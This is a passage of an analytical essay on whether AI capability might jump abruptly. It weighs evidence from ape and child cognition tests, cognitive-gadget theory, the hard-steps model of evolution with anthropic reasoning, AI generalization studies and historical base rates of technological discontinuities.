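Herrmann and colleagues designed their comparison of children and apes to test whether humans have more general intelligence or a special set of social skills. They tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant spent between three and five hours on 16 tasks. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by about the same amount throughout. Their average scores were:

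| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks overall | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Social tasks overall | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' attention and aims | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The result seems to favour a narrow social addition, but it depends heavily on a few trials. Participants had only three trials each of learning by watching, yet this skill accounts for about two-thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees. Without it, the gap falls from 38 percentage points to 20.

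The tie between chimpanzees and toddlers on tasks about causes also depends on a single trial, in which participants had to use a stick to reach a reward. In that trial, 74 per cent of the chimpanzees, whose average age was ten, succeeded, compared with 23 per cent of the toddlers. On the other three tasks about causes, the toddlers averaged 80 per cent and the chimpanzees 63. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, such as other people's thoughts, which would be a much broader addition than a set of social skills.

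The tests may also miss differences in general intelligence. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored largely on par with apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. But in the analysis of 24 primate groups, great apes clearly outperformed monkeys. If these tests can't reliably distinguish a macaque from a chimpanzee, equal scores for a toddler and a chimpanzee don't show that they have the same general ability.

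Dogs are better evidence that a narrow addition is possible. They do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones, so selection for life with people seems to have improved their social skills without making them better at everything else.

A narrow addition could still have very wide effects. A child who learns well from others can pick up cooking, counting and boat-building from people who already know how. This skill is a specialised tool for acquiring other tools. Burkart and colleagues think that selection for social learning would also have improved general learning, because a young animal that watches an expert still has to practise alone. On that account, Hanson, who emphasises culture, and Yudkowsky, who emphasises general ability, are describing two parts of the same process.

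### Tools that people learn

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets* that culture supplies some of the mind's tools as well as the knowledge they work on. Her clearest example is reading, which each child has to be taught and acquires through a general ability to learn. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so evolution has had little chance to produce a module for reading. Yet skilled reading looks like an evolved module, because readers recognise words quickly and automatically and rely on a specific part of the brain to do it.

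Gerrans (2023) explains in *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets* how Heyes extends this to imitation, language and working out what other people think. Psychologists used to believe that newborns copied adults who stuck out their tongues, but the most thorough controlled study found no imitation. Babies seem to stick out their tongues whenever they are excited. Heyes also argues from experiments on how people learn to link movements they see with movements they make. If imitation were inborn, people should find it harder to learn a response that doesn't match what they see, and she concludes that they don't.

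Heyes's account of understanding other minds is less secure. Infants look towards the place where a person last saw an object, even if somebody has since moved it, long before they can explain what someone else believes. Chimpanzees also look there. Heyes explains this as a simple learned association between people and places. Gerrans finds her general case persuasive but notes that her approach needs a separate explanation for each such result.

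Burkart and colleagues describe a similar process in other animals. Chimpanzees from groups that use tools tend to see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other groups don't. Practice can make a learned skill so fast and effortless that it resembles an inborn one. Specialised mental tools in an adult are therefore poor evidence against a general mechanism, because a general learner could have built them.

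Language models show that a general learning method can produce specialized abilities. Gerrans points out that their training uses general statistical methods on text about every subject, with no separate module for grammar. Yet researchers have found patterns inside such models that correspond to grammatical categories, which some linguists thought a general learner could never acquire. GPT-4 also did about as well as seven-year-old children on standard tests of understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. But models read far more text than any child hears, so these results leave open how children acquire the same abilities.

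The linguist Noam Chomsky has proposed something closer to Yudkowsky's idea of a small change with enormous effects. He argues that a minor mutation gave humans an operation called Merge, which combines two units into a larger one that can itself be combined with others. Repeating it produces sentences of unlimited length, and perhaps complex thoughts of every kind. A single new mechanism would then have affected the whole mind. Neuroscientists have not yet found decisive evidence for this proposal.

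### A core, small innovations or many services

Yudkowsky infers from human evolution that there is a core of general intelligence that AI developers may come across. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, he granted that the language model GPT-3 and the game-playing program MuZero covered more subjects or games than an animal at a comparable stage. But he called their generality shallow, saying that gradient descent had given them a great many simple patterns without the deeper machinery that even a chimpanzee has.

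This argument needs a way to measure a system's depth independently of its results. Without one, its proponents can call any success by an existing system shallow until the world changes. The claim that a deeper mechanism exists would be much easier to test if its proponents specified which tasks shallow systems could never do.

Hanson doubts that intelligence has a single core mechanism. In a 2011 blog post, "The Betterness Explosion", he compares intelligence to "betterness". Both words summarise how well many different things work, and nobody expects a grand theory of betterness that would suddenly improve everything. On this view, developers make AI more capable by adding many separate tools and a lot of knowledge.

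Hanson has also asked how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of progress comes from a few large advances. Citation counts are one source of evidence. In 2008, Filippo Radicchi, Santo Fortunato and Claudio Castellano divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and found that the resulting distributions were nearly the same across fields. Hanson takes such data to suggest that AI research is no lumpier than other research.

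Citations, though, measure how useful a paper was to other researchers, which may have little to do with how much it improved any system. In every field, a few papers also receive far more citations than the rest, so even if AI is a typical field, it could occasionally produce a very large advance.

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, described a future of many tools in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expects companies to develop a growing range of AI services, each focused on a type of task. Someone who wants a bridge might use separate services to design it, check its safety and organise the construction. Together the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could, without any one system having broad goals. Drexler also distinguishes the ability to learn from skills already learned, since a system that can learn surgery can't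 operate on anyone until it has learned how.

His view allows for fast progress. One of the services is developing new services, so AI could speed up AI research without a general core. Critics reply that a single system that understands the whole job may do it better than a chain of specialized systems, which would give companies a reason to build one.

### Current AI systems

Developers have mostly chosen general models. The leading companies use one family of models for conversation, programming, images and mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialised systems, one for geometry. A year later, Google and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard with versions of their general language models, which solved five of the six problems. In programming, OpenAI first tuned a model for the 2024 International Olympiad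 in Informatics and designed a special strategy for selecting its answers. Its later general model, o3, did better on the same problems without that strategy.

These results count only partly against Drexler's forecast of separate systems, because general models now use search engines, calculators, programming tools and proof checkers. A product that looks like one mind often relies on many services.

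It is less clear how far training in one subject improves others. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models that developers had trained to reason, mainly on mathematics. Most gained little in other subjects. The researchers then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. Reinforcement learning also improved the model at other tasks, while imitating worked solutions often made it worse at them.

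Another 2025 study, by Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues, applied reinforcement learning to models in six fields. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training came from a different field, but improved at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mainly when trained on those tasks directly. The researchers explain this by the large amount of mathematics, code and science in the models' first stage of training. If they are right, training in one field partly brings out abilities the model already has, and helps less where it has few. Both studies used fairly small models, and training may transfer more between fields in larger ones.

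AI models' test scores also show a general factor. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared dozens of language models on standard tests and found that one dimension accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between them, twice the usual figure for people. But like *g* in people, this factor describes a population rather than an individual. Developers usually train larger models with more computing power and more text on every subject, so scores would rise together even if each model used separate machinery for each subject.

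AI models' abilities are still uneven. In July 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated how long a person needs for the tasks that the best models fail half the time. The estimate was an hour or more for many tests of programming and reasoning, but about two minutes for operating ordinary software through a screen. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* points out that companies were then paying for separate training in skills such as web browsing and spreadsheets. If models could learn on the job as people do, there would be little reason to train them in these skills beforehand.

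The same training method works in almost every field, but developers still have to supply much of the practice separately for each one. This pattern fits a general learner with uneven experience better than it fits either a complete core of general intelligence or a set of unrelated tools.

### General mechanisms can improve smoothly

A general mechanism makes it possible for every ability to jump at once, but it doesn't make a jump likely. If a mechanism shared by 100 fields improves through 1,000 advances, each making it 0.5 per cent better, all the fields improve together by a factor of about 150, and no single advance stands out. Primates may be an example. The general factor that Burkart and colleagues describe rises with brain size across species, so the best evidence for a common mechanism is also evidence that it can improve gradually.

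Separate tools can produce a jump as well, if a job needs all of them. Take a job with 20 steps, each of which depends on a different tool, and suppose that one failure ruins the result:

| Reliability of each tool | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The tools improve modestly, but the system goes from almost useless to fairly dependable. If one of the 20 tools is missing, the chance of success is zero however good the others are, and adding it could suddenly make the whole job possible. People can make this jump smaller by doing the missing step themselves, as Ngo argued about partly capable AI.

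Hanson could accept a general mechanism and still expect gradual progress if it improves through many small innovations, and Yudkowsky could accept that minds are full of specialised tools and still expect a jump when the last essential one arrives. Their disagreement depends less on whether intelligence is one thing than on how large the remaining advances are and how useful a system is before it has them. Neuron counts and test correlations provide little evidence about either. A mechanism with a threshold, like the one for copying accuracy in Lewis and Laland's simulations, would support Yudkowsky's view, but it could just as easily be a specialised skill as a general one.

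## Whether human intelligence was a lucky accident

Yudkowsky infers from the short time between apes and humans that large gains in intelligence were easy to evolve. This assumes that human history is typical of how apes evolve, which it may not be. Only an intelligent species can ask how intelligence evolved, so every species that asks will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, even if this happened on only one planet in a trillion. Philosophers call this bias an observation selection effect.

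Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we probably wouldn't find it on Earth, so its presence in bats and dolphins is evidence that it isn't. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because we couldn't have come from a planet without it, however hard it was to evolve.

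### Two ways to reason about being here

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) considers two extreme possibilities. Either most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence, or only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. How strongly our existence supports the first depends on a disputed principle of probability.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses in which many observers exist.

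Suppose a fair coin determines how many people come into existence, each in a numbered room. Heads produces 10 people and tails produces 1,000. You know this and are in one of the rooms. With self-sampling alone, heads and tails are still equally likely. If you then learn that your room number is between 1 and 10, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone has such a number if the coin lands heads, but only 1 per cent of people do if it lands tails. With self-indication added, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads, because it produces 100 times as many people. Learning that your room number is between 1 and 10 then makes the odds even.

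Self-sampling supports the worry that human intelligence was a lucky accident. All evolved observers find that intelligence evolved, whether it is common or rare, so our existence favours neither possibility. Self-indication multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because there would then be that many times as many planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who accepts self-indication should still think intelligence evolves easily even if all other evidence is a trillion trillion to one against it.

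This doesn't mean we should expect intelligence to evolve as easily as possible. If it usually evolved within a few hundred million years, few observers would find themselves on a planet where it took four billion. If it were very common nearby, another species might have settled Earth before we evolved.

The self-indication assumption has troubling consequences, though. Anyone who accepts it and gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that we live in one. The assumption also nearly settles whether human intelligence was a lucky accident before anyone has looked at the biology. The argument from human evolution would be stronger if it also worked with the self-sampling assumption alone, under which the details of Earth's history matter.

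### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Our existence guarantees that each ingredient of human intelligence evolved at least once, among our ancestors, but not that any of them evolved again in another lineage. Clever animals only distantly related to us are therefore ordinary evidence about how easily those ingredients evolve, just as bats and dolphins are for sonar.

Shulman and Bostrom give three examples of intelligence evolving in lineages separate from ours. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use, and they have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. The crow lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook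 to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to the great apes in tool use and sense of number.

These cases make it unlikely that getting from a simple nervous system to the intelligence of a crow took extraordinary luck, but luck could have played a part at several other points. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, so the wormlike ancestor could have had some rare feature that made its descendants' brains easy to improve. Traits that evolve separately can still depend on a shared inheritance, as eyes do. They evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use a family of light-sensitive proteins already present in a common ancestor.

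Crow and octopus brains may also work in ways that could never support human-level intelligence, just as a chess program's methods don't help it write a letter. No other lineage has reached the human level, which could mean that the last stage of evolution toward it was the improbable one.

The absence of other species at the human level of intelligence is only limited evidence that the last stretch of evolution toward it was hard. If the first species to reach that level usually crowds out its rivals, as humans may have done, most such species will be alone there even if the last stretch was easy.

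Shulman concludes that either human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, or it is a very improbable step up from animals like chimpanzees and crows, or our distant ancestor had an unusually extensible brain. Comparing humans with other animals can't show which is true, but the timing of events in Earth's history provides some further evidence.

### How lucky steps fall in time

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence had taken about half of the Sun's expected lifetime to appear. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) explains why he found this odd. The pace of evolution has no obvious connection to how long a star burns, so the average time that intelligence needs to evolve should be far shorter or far longer than the star's lifetime. If it were far shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. Carter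 concluded that it was far longer and that we are one of the rare cases in which intelligence evolved in time.

Carter proposed that the evolution of human intelligence depended on a few exceptionally difficult events, now known as hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that would probably happen given unlimited time but is unlikely in the time available.

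Hanson illustrates the consequences with five combination locks, which someone has one hour to open by trial and error, one after another. Most attempts fail. In the few that succeed, the average times are:

| Lock | Average time with no limit | Average time in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
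| 5 | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

About 14 minutes also remain at the end. Someone who saw only the successes couldn't tell that the fifth lock was ten times as hard as the fourth.

Suppose that a step takes *A* years on average, that *A* is much longer than the habitable period *T*, and that the chance of success is the same every year, about 1/*A*. Then if the step happens before the habitable period ends, every date in that period is equally likely.

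Suppose *n* such steps must happen in order. The chance that they happen in *n* particular years is about 1/(*A*₁*A*₂…*Aₙ*), which is the same for any set of dates in the right order. On planets where all the steps happen, their dates are therefore distributed like *n* random points on a line of length *T*. The difficulty of the steps affects how many planets complete them, but not when the steps happen on those planets.

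The *n* points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps with an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1), and by symmetry every gap has the same distribution. The first gap is longer than *x* only if all *n* points fall after *x*, which has a probability of (1 − *x*/*T*)ⁿ. The chance that a given gap is shorter than *x* is therefore

1 − (1 − *x*/*T*)ⁿ.

The last gap is the time that remains after the final hard step. Earth probably has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, less than Carter first assumed. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. With 20 steps, the same formula gives about 1 per cent. So our past could include a few extraordinary pieces of luck, but the timing is strong evidence against hundreds of them.

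### The last six million years

To apply the formula to human origins, take five hard steps and a habitable period of 5 billion years. The chance that a given gap is shorter than 6 million years is

1 − (1 − 0.006/5)⁵ ≈ 0.6 per cent.

It is therefore very unlikely that two hard steps happened after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one did. One is still possible, because some hard step has to be the last, and a species that can study its own origins might appear soon after it.

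Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that the stretch from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short to be a plausible hard step, so it was probably about as easy for natural selection as it looks. If he is right, his estimates of how hard it was to improve a hominin brain need no large correction for luck.

But the relevant gap starts when the step first becomes possible, just as work on the fifth lock starts when the fourth one opens. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the step to human intelligence became possible only with hominins or their immediate ancestors. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, counts the emergence of humans as the last hard step, because nothing fundamental seems to have prevented a technological species from evolving at any time in the past 500 million years. With the same five steps and 5 billion years, the starting point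 makes a great difference:

| When the step first became possible | Length of the wait | Chance that a hard step takes no longer |
|---|---|---|
| Split from chimpanzees | 6 million years | 0.6% |
| First great apes | about 16 million years | 1.6% |
| First primates | about 70 million years | 7% |
| Early complex animals | 500 million years | 41% |

Yudkowsky's argument is strong if human intelligence could only be built on an ape's brain. But the last step to human intelligence could easily have been a hard one if evolution could also have started from a brain like a crow's or an octopus's. The more suitable these animals' brains were as a starting point, the more opportunities evolution had to reach the human level, and the more surprising it is that only one lineage reached it.

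The formula also covers only luck that takes many attempts. In *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025), Hanson contrasts this with a step that life gets only one chance at, because life falls into a state and stays there. For example, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that whichever kind of nervous system evolves first might occupy the available niches and keep out better designs. Most planets would then be stuck with brains that don't scale, while evolution on a lucky few would continue without delay. This kind of luck leaves no long gap in the record, so timing can't show how much of it there was.

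### A lucky part and an easy part

*Computation complexity of AGI design* proposes a way for rapid progress to follow a hard step. Human intelligence might have one component so complicated that natural selection could produce it only by extraordinary luck, and another simple enough for selection to improve in the ordinary way.

For a long time, our ancestors had an early version of the easy component, which worked with a crude substitute for the hard one. Then a chimpanzee-like ancestor acquired the hard component by luck. The easy component could now do much more, so selection quickly adapted it to work with the hard one. The fossils of the last six million years would show only this easy process, not the improbable event that started it.

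This fits the timing only if the easy component was available long before the other one. The post's best candidate for a recent prerequisite is hands, which it dates to about 100 million years ago. On the assumptions used above, a hard step has a 10 per cent chance of happening within 100 million years of becoming possible, so the story is somewhat unlikely but far from impossible.

There is little direct evidence for such a component. Neuron counts and brain anatomy show that the human brain is an enlarged and partly rewired primate brain, but they might not reveal a change in how its circuits compute. One reader of the post thinks the lucky step came earlier, since chimpanzees already seem to show self-awareness, problem solving and some understanding of other minds.

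The post also argues that engineers could probably never design the hard component and would have to copy it from the brain. Since then, developers have built AI systems with broad abilities by training general networks on data, without copying any component of this kind. Either the component doesn't exist, or other mechanisms can do much of what it does. This is a good reason to doubt the post's forecast about AI, but it doesn't rule out a lucky event in human evolution.

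The luck could also have come too early to show up in the human record. Shulman suggests a neural architecture that happened to scale well, which might have made no visible difference for hundreds of millions of years. Yudkowsky accepts that there may have been a hard step before the first mammals. He claims only that evolving from those mammals to humans was no harder than it looks.

### Are there any hard steps?

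In 2021, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Michael Bonsall defended Carter's conclusion with a statistical model. They started with very broad assumptions about how long each major transition should take and updated them using the dates of the transitions on Earth. They found that the expected transition times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They acknowledged that this conclusion might not hold if something else explains why the transitions took hundreds of millions of years.

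Mills and colleagues suggest that the important transitions couldn't happen until the environment allowed them, for example until the air contained enough oxygen, and then happened fairly quickly. On this view, humans appeared late because Earth became suitable for them late. They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, only to have produced a testable alternative.

They also question the usual evidence that a step was improbable, that it happened only once. Other lineages may have evolved the same innovation and died out. In 2006, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij looked at groups that had fairly recently evolved an innovation that also appeared elsewhere. Between 50 and 75 per cent of the groups with a fossil record had five species or fewer, so many could easily vanish. Over a billion years, such extinctions could make an innovation that evolved several times look unique.

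The same doubt applies to humans. The published version of *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model* surveys eight sets of proposed hard steps, all of which include *Homo sapiens* or something equivalent. But every human mental ability seems to have some precursor in other animals. Several hominin lineages may have been approaching human-level intelligence when ours reached it and prevented the others from doing so. These lineages were closely related, though, so they might all have inherited the results of the same lucky accident.

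Hanson grants that each known transition could have happened only once conditions were right. But he objects that Mills and colleagues don't explain why the great transitions are spread fairly evenly over Earth's history, or why the gaps between them are about as long as the time Earth has left. Mills and colleagues' five candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans, and the gaps between these average 0.84 billion years.

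The even spacing is weaker support than it appears. Those gaps have a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion years, compared with about 0.7 billion for gaps between five random points on a line of 5 billion years. The candidates are therefore spaced more evenly than the model would usually predict, perhaps partly because people looked for candidates that were well spread out. The similarity between the gaps and the time remaining is harder to dismiss, since nobody could choose the time remaining, but it is a single coincidence.

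Watson combines the two explanations. A hard step might start a change in the whole planet, and the next one might be impossible until that change is complete. With *n* hard steps and a total delay of *D*, the last step happens on average at

(*nT* + *D*)/(*n* + 1).

If humans appeared 80 per cent of the way through a habitable period of 5.7 billion years, the best fit without delays is four hard steps. With 1.5 billion years of delays, the best fit falls to between two and three steps, counting the emergence of humans as one. The delays barely affect the calculation for the ape-to-human stretch. With three steps and 4.2 billion years available, the chance of a gap under 6 million years is still only about 0.4 per cent.

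Catastrophes could have a larger effect on the chance of a short gap between steps. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends Carter's model to include disasters that undo earlier steps. If a disaster can wipe out an innovation at any time, the planets that succeed tend to be those where the next step came quickly. If such a disaster happened every 100 million years on average, the chance of a gap under 6 million years would rise to about 6 per cent. A short gap would then be weaker evidence that the next step was easy.

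Telescope observations of other planets may help settle part of this dispute. Watson expects atmospheres rich in oxygen from photosynthesis to be very rare, while Mills and colleagues expect them to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. The observations would test whether photosynthesis was a hard step, but not whether the step from ape to human was. If Mills and colleagues are right about that step too, luck did not shorten the time apes took to evolve into humans, and Yudkowsky can use that time as evidence without correcting for luck.

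### Rarity and abruptness

How rarely evolution reaches human-level intelligence is a separate question from how abruptly ability rises near that level. The possible answers can occur in any combination:

| | Ability rises abruptly | Ability rises gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is common | Most lineages of clever social animals eventually cross a threshold for cumulative culture | Many easy improvements each add a little |
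| Intelligence is rare | A lucky last component makes the rest of the brain far more powerful | A lucky early design scales well, and brains then improve steadily |

The existence of clever animals and the dates of great transitions are evidence about the rows, but they are almost no help with the columns, which depend on how much ability each change added. A step that took a billion years to evolve could add very little ability by itself, and one that took 100,000 years could add a great deal.

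Shulman and Bostrom mainly wanted to know whether evolution shows that people can build human-level AI. One way to build it would be to repeat evolution on a computer. They estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second, before any reduction from a better-designed search. The fastest supercomputer at the time could do 10¹⁶. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, a reliable repetition might need a million times as much computation. The extra computation would affect how soon this method could work, but not whether AI ability would jump once it did.

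Rarity may still be relevant to how much warning people get. Shulman notes that if the hard steps came early, AI at the level of a mouse or chimpanzee might appear only shortly before AI at the human level. This could happen without a jump, because if the same stages are hard for engineers as for evolution, the remaining distance would be short enough to cover quickly even at a steady pace.

Yudkowsky uses the same idea to give a more specific warning that if many AI projects got stuck at about the same point below the level of a mouse, that point might correspond to evolution's hard step, and the first system to get past it could improve very quickly. He has little confidence in this warning because it rests on a complicated argument that he can't see how to simplify. He also points out that what was hard for evolution may not be hard for engineers. Complex cells and multicellular bodies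 may each have taken evolution about a billion years, but engineers have had no comparable difficulty building complex machines out of complex parts.

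## How much a single case can show

Human origins are only one observation, even if luck played no part in them. How far they should change anyone's mind depends mainly on *p*, the probability that they would look abrupt if gains in intelligence are not inherently abrupt. Gains are inherently abrupt if any process that improves minds would, somewhere near the human level, find small changes that bring very large gains.

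If gains are inherently abrupt, the chance that human origins would look abrupt is at most 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1/*p*. Someone who starts out giving inherent abruptness a probability of *q* can end up no higher than

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*).

| Starting probability | Highest result if *p* = 0.5 | if *p* = 0.3 | if *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 15% | 51% |
| 20% | 33% | 45% | 83% |
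| 50% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Someone who initially gives inherent abruptness a 20 per cent chance should still lean against it if *p* is 0.3, but strongly favour it if *p* is 0.05.

Christiano makes this point in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in their exchange. Christiano's own explanation is that selection began to favour technology and culture only late, and he writes that the prior probability of this explanation "upper bounds the possible update about the nature of intelligence". Suppose the explanation has a 40 per cent chance of being true if gains are not inherently abrupt, and that it would produce an apparent jump three times out of four. Then *p* is at least 0.3.

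Other explanations raise *p*. If three independent ones each had a 10 per cent chance of producing an apparent jump, the chance that at least one would do so is 27 per cent. A critic can therefore weaken the evolutionary argument a good deal without showing that any particular alternative is likely.

The figures in the table are also maximums, because they assume that inherent abruptness was certain to make human origins look abrupt. If the chance was only 60 per cent, then with *p* at 0.3 the likelihood ratio falls from 3.3 to 2, and a starting probability of 20 per cent rises only to 33. Some discount seems right, because *Homo sapiens* existed for almost 300,000 years before anyone farmed, which is slower than one would expect if gains were sudden. People also chose this example knowing how it turned out. If apes had come to power slowly, people would probably have cited a different precedent.

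### The cost of explaining the case away

Yudkowsky thinks *p* is small. In the exchange with Christiano, he argues that a theory often has a low prior probability if it includes specific claims about the world to explain away a few awkward facts.

That may be true of such theories in general, but Christiano's is not especially strange. Changes in what selection favours are ordinary in biology. The ability to digest milk as an adult was of little use until people kept herds, and then it spread through several populations within a few thousand years. Christiano's theory therefore doesn't require a new kind of process, though he still has to show that something similar happened to culture.

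Yudkowsky also argues that humans are not the only awkward case, citing nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2. More cases would make a big difference. If two independent histories each had a 30 per cent chance of looking abrupt anyway, both would do so only 9 per cent of the time, and a person who began with 20 per cent confidence in a sudden jump could reach 74 per cent. But Yudkowsky picked these examples because they look abrupt, so they can't replace a count that includes smooth cases.

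His other reply is that, whatever selection was favouring, humans prove that a small change to an ape's mind can bring a very wide range of abilities, so AI developers might find such a change too. This reply does not depend on *p*.

That seems right, but knowing that a design exists doesn't help much in predicting when anyone will find it. A reader of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that some program far more intelligent than us presumably also exists, from which we can't infer much about takeoff speed. Christiano can accept that human minds are possible and still expect developers to build weaker general systems first.

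AI Impacts argues that if evolution wasn't selecting for human success, it should be possible to make agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that are like humans but somewhat less capable. One extinct hominin nearly fits that description.

### Other hominins as partial repeats

*Homo floresiensis* made its sophisticated tools with a brain barely larger than a chimpanzee's. If a brain that small could support a humanlike way of life, then at least one species occupied the levels between ape and human. But the species may have descended from a larger-brained ancestor and kept wiring that evolved in the bigger brain, so it isn't a clean test. *Homo naledi*, whose brain was only a little larger, might be a second example. Some of its discoverers argue that it buried its dead, but other researchers dispute this.

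Very large brains seem to have evolved in more than one human lineage, which makes the final stage of brain growth look less like a fluke. The last common ancestor of Neanderthals, Denisovans and modern humans lived perhaps 600,000 years ago and probably had a smaller brain than any of the three. Researchers first identified the Denisovans from DNA in a Siberian finger bone, and in 2025 they attributed a skull from Harbin in China, with a brain volume of about 1,420 ml, to the same group.

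Neither group ever farmed or became numerous, but they died out too early to show whether they eventually would have. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, some 28,000 years before farming began anywhere, and our own lineage had not jumped by then either. The two groups therefore shouldn't be counted as large-brained lineages without a jump, against one with. Their record does count against the idea that a human-sized brain quickly transforms a lineage's place in the world, since several lineages had one for a very long time without that happening.

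Shared ancestry reduces what these extra cases can add. If *n* cases have an average correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula says that they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Humans and Neanderthals shared roughly 90 per cent of the time since the split from chimpanzees. Taking 0.9 as the correlation, the two lineages are worth 1.05 independent cases. If all five species or groups had an average correlation of 0.75, they would be worth 1.25. Shared time is a crude stand-in for correlation, and it fits traits that drift at random better than traits under selection. Interbreeding makes matters worse, because most people outside Africa still carry a little Neanderthal DNA.

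Our extinct relatives add little to the sample, which remains close to one. They are more useful for separating causes that always occur together in living humans. *Homo floresiensis*, for example, had advanced tools but a small brain.

### Abrupt changes elsewhere in evolution

An abrupt change in evolution may reveal little about its cause. Biologists estimate that multicellular life, for example, evolved from single cells at least 25 times. In 2012 William Ratcliff and colleagues reported evolving a simple form of it in the laboratory. They grew yeast in flasks and used the cells that sank fastest to start each new culture. Within 60 days all ten populations consisted mainly of snowflake-shaped clusters. Researchers later found that disabling a single gene was enough to make yeast cells form such clusters.

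A very small change can thus produce a new kind of organism, but that organism's effects on the world may take far longer to appear. The oldest generally accepted fossils of multicellular algae are more than a billion years old, while large animals appeared less than 600 million years ago. Most of the lineages that became multicellular never produced anything as complex as large animals.

The comparison with yeast raises *p*, because a small change can evidently have huge delayed effects without any special property of intelligence. But it also suggests that new forms of organisation occasionally transform the world, and AI might be one of them. Deciding whether it is requires some knowledge of how AI works, which can't be learned from yeast.

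In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky uses a stricter standard. He imagines a graph of how much complex order appeared on Earth in each unit of time, and says it would have two breaks, at the beginning of life and at the arrival of human intelligence. A beneficial mutation might need hundreds of generations to spread, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. The graph has no agreed units, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters. It is hard, though, to infer a third break from two in four billion years. Human engineers already design things deliberately, so it isn't obvious that AI would change the method of design as much as humans did.

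### The base rate in technology

AI is a technology, so it also helps to ask how often technologies improve suddenly. AI Impacts collected inventions that people thought might have caused sudden progress and looked for measures with historical data. It then counted how many years early each advance came relative to a trend, usually a straight line or an exponential curve.

The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge length to syphilis deaths. Twenty trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained one of at least a century. When they required a clear earlier trend, 12 still had a jump of a century or more. Grace describes the ten events responsible, which include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph and a German gun that shelled Paris from 75 miles away.

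The rate of such large, robust jumps depends heavily on what one counts:

| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 32% |
| Share of all progress that came from them | 14% |
| New data points that were one | 1.4% |
| Average number per trend per year | 0.001 |

The last row is relevant to whether AI will jump next year, and the first to whether it will ever jump. The second row is probably the most relevant to takeoff, where the question is whether AI will jump to the level at which it transforms the world, if it reaches that level at all. About 14 per cent of the progress in these trends came in jumps. The true figure for technology in general is probably lower, given how AI Impacts selected the trends.

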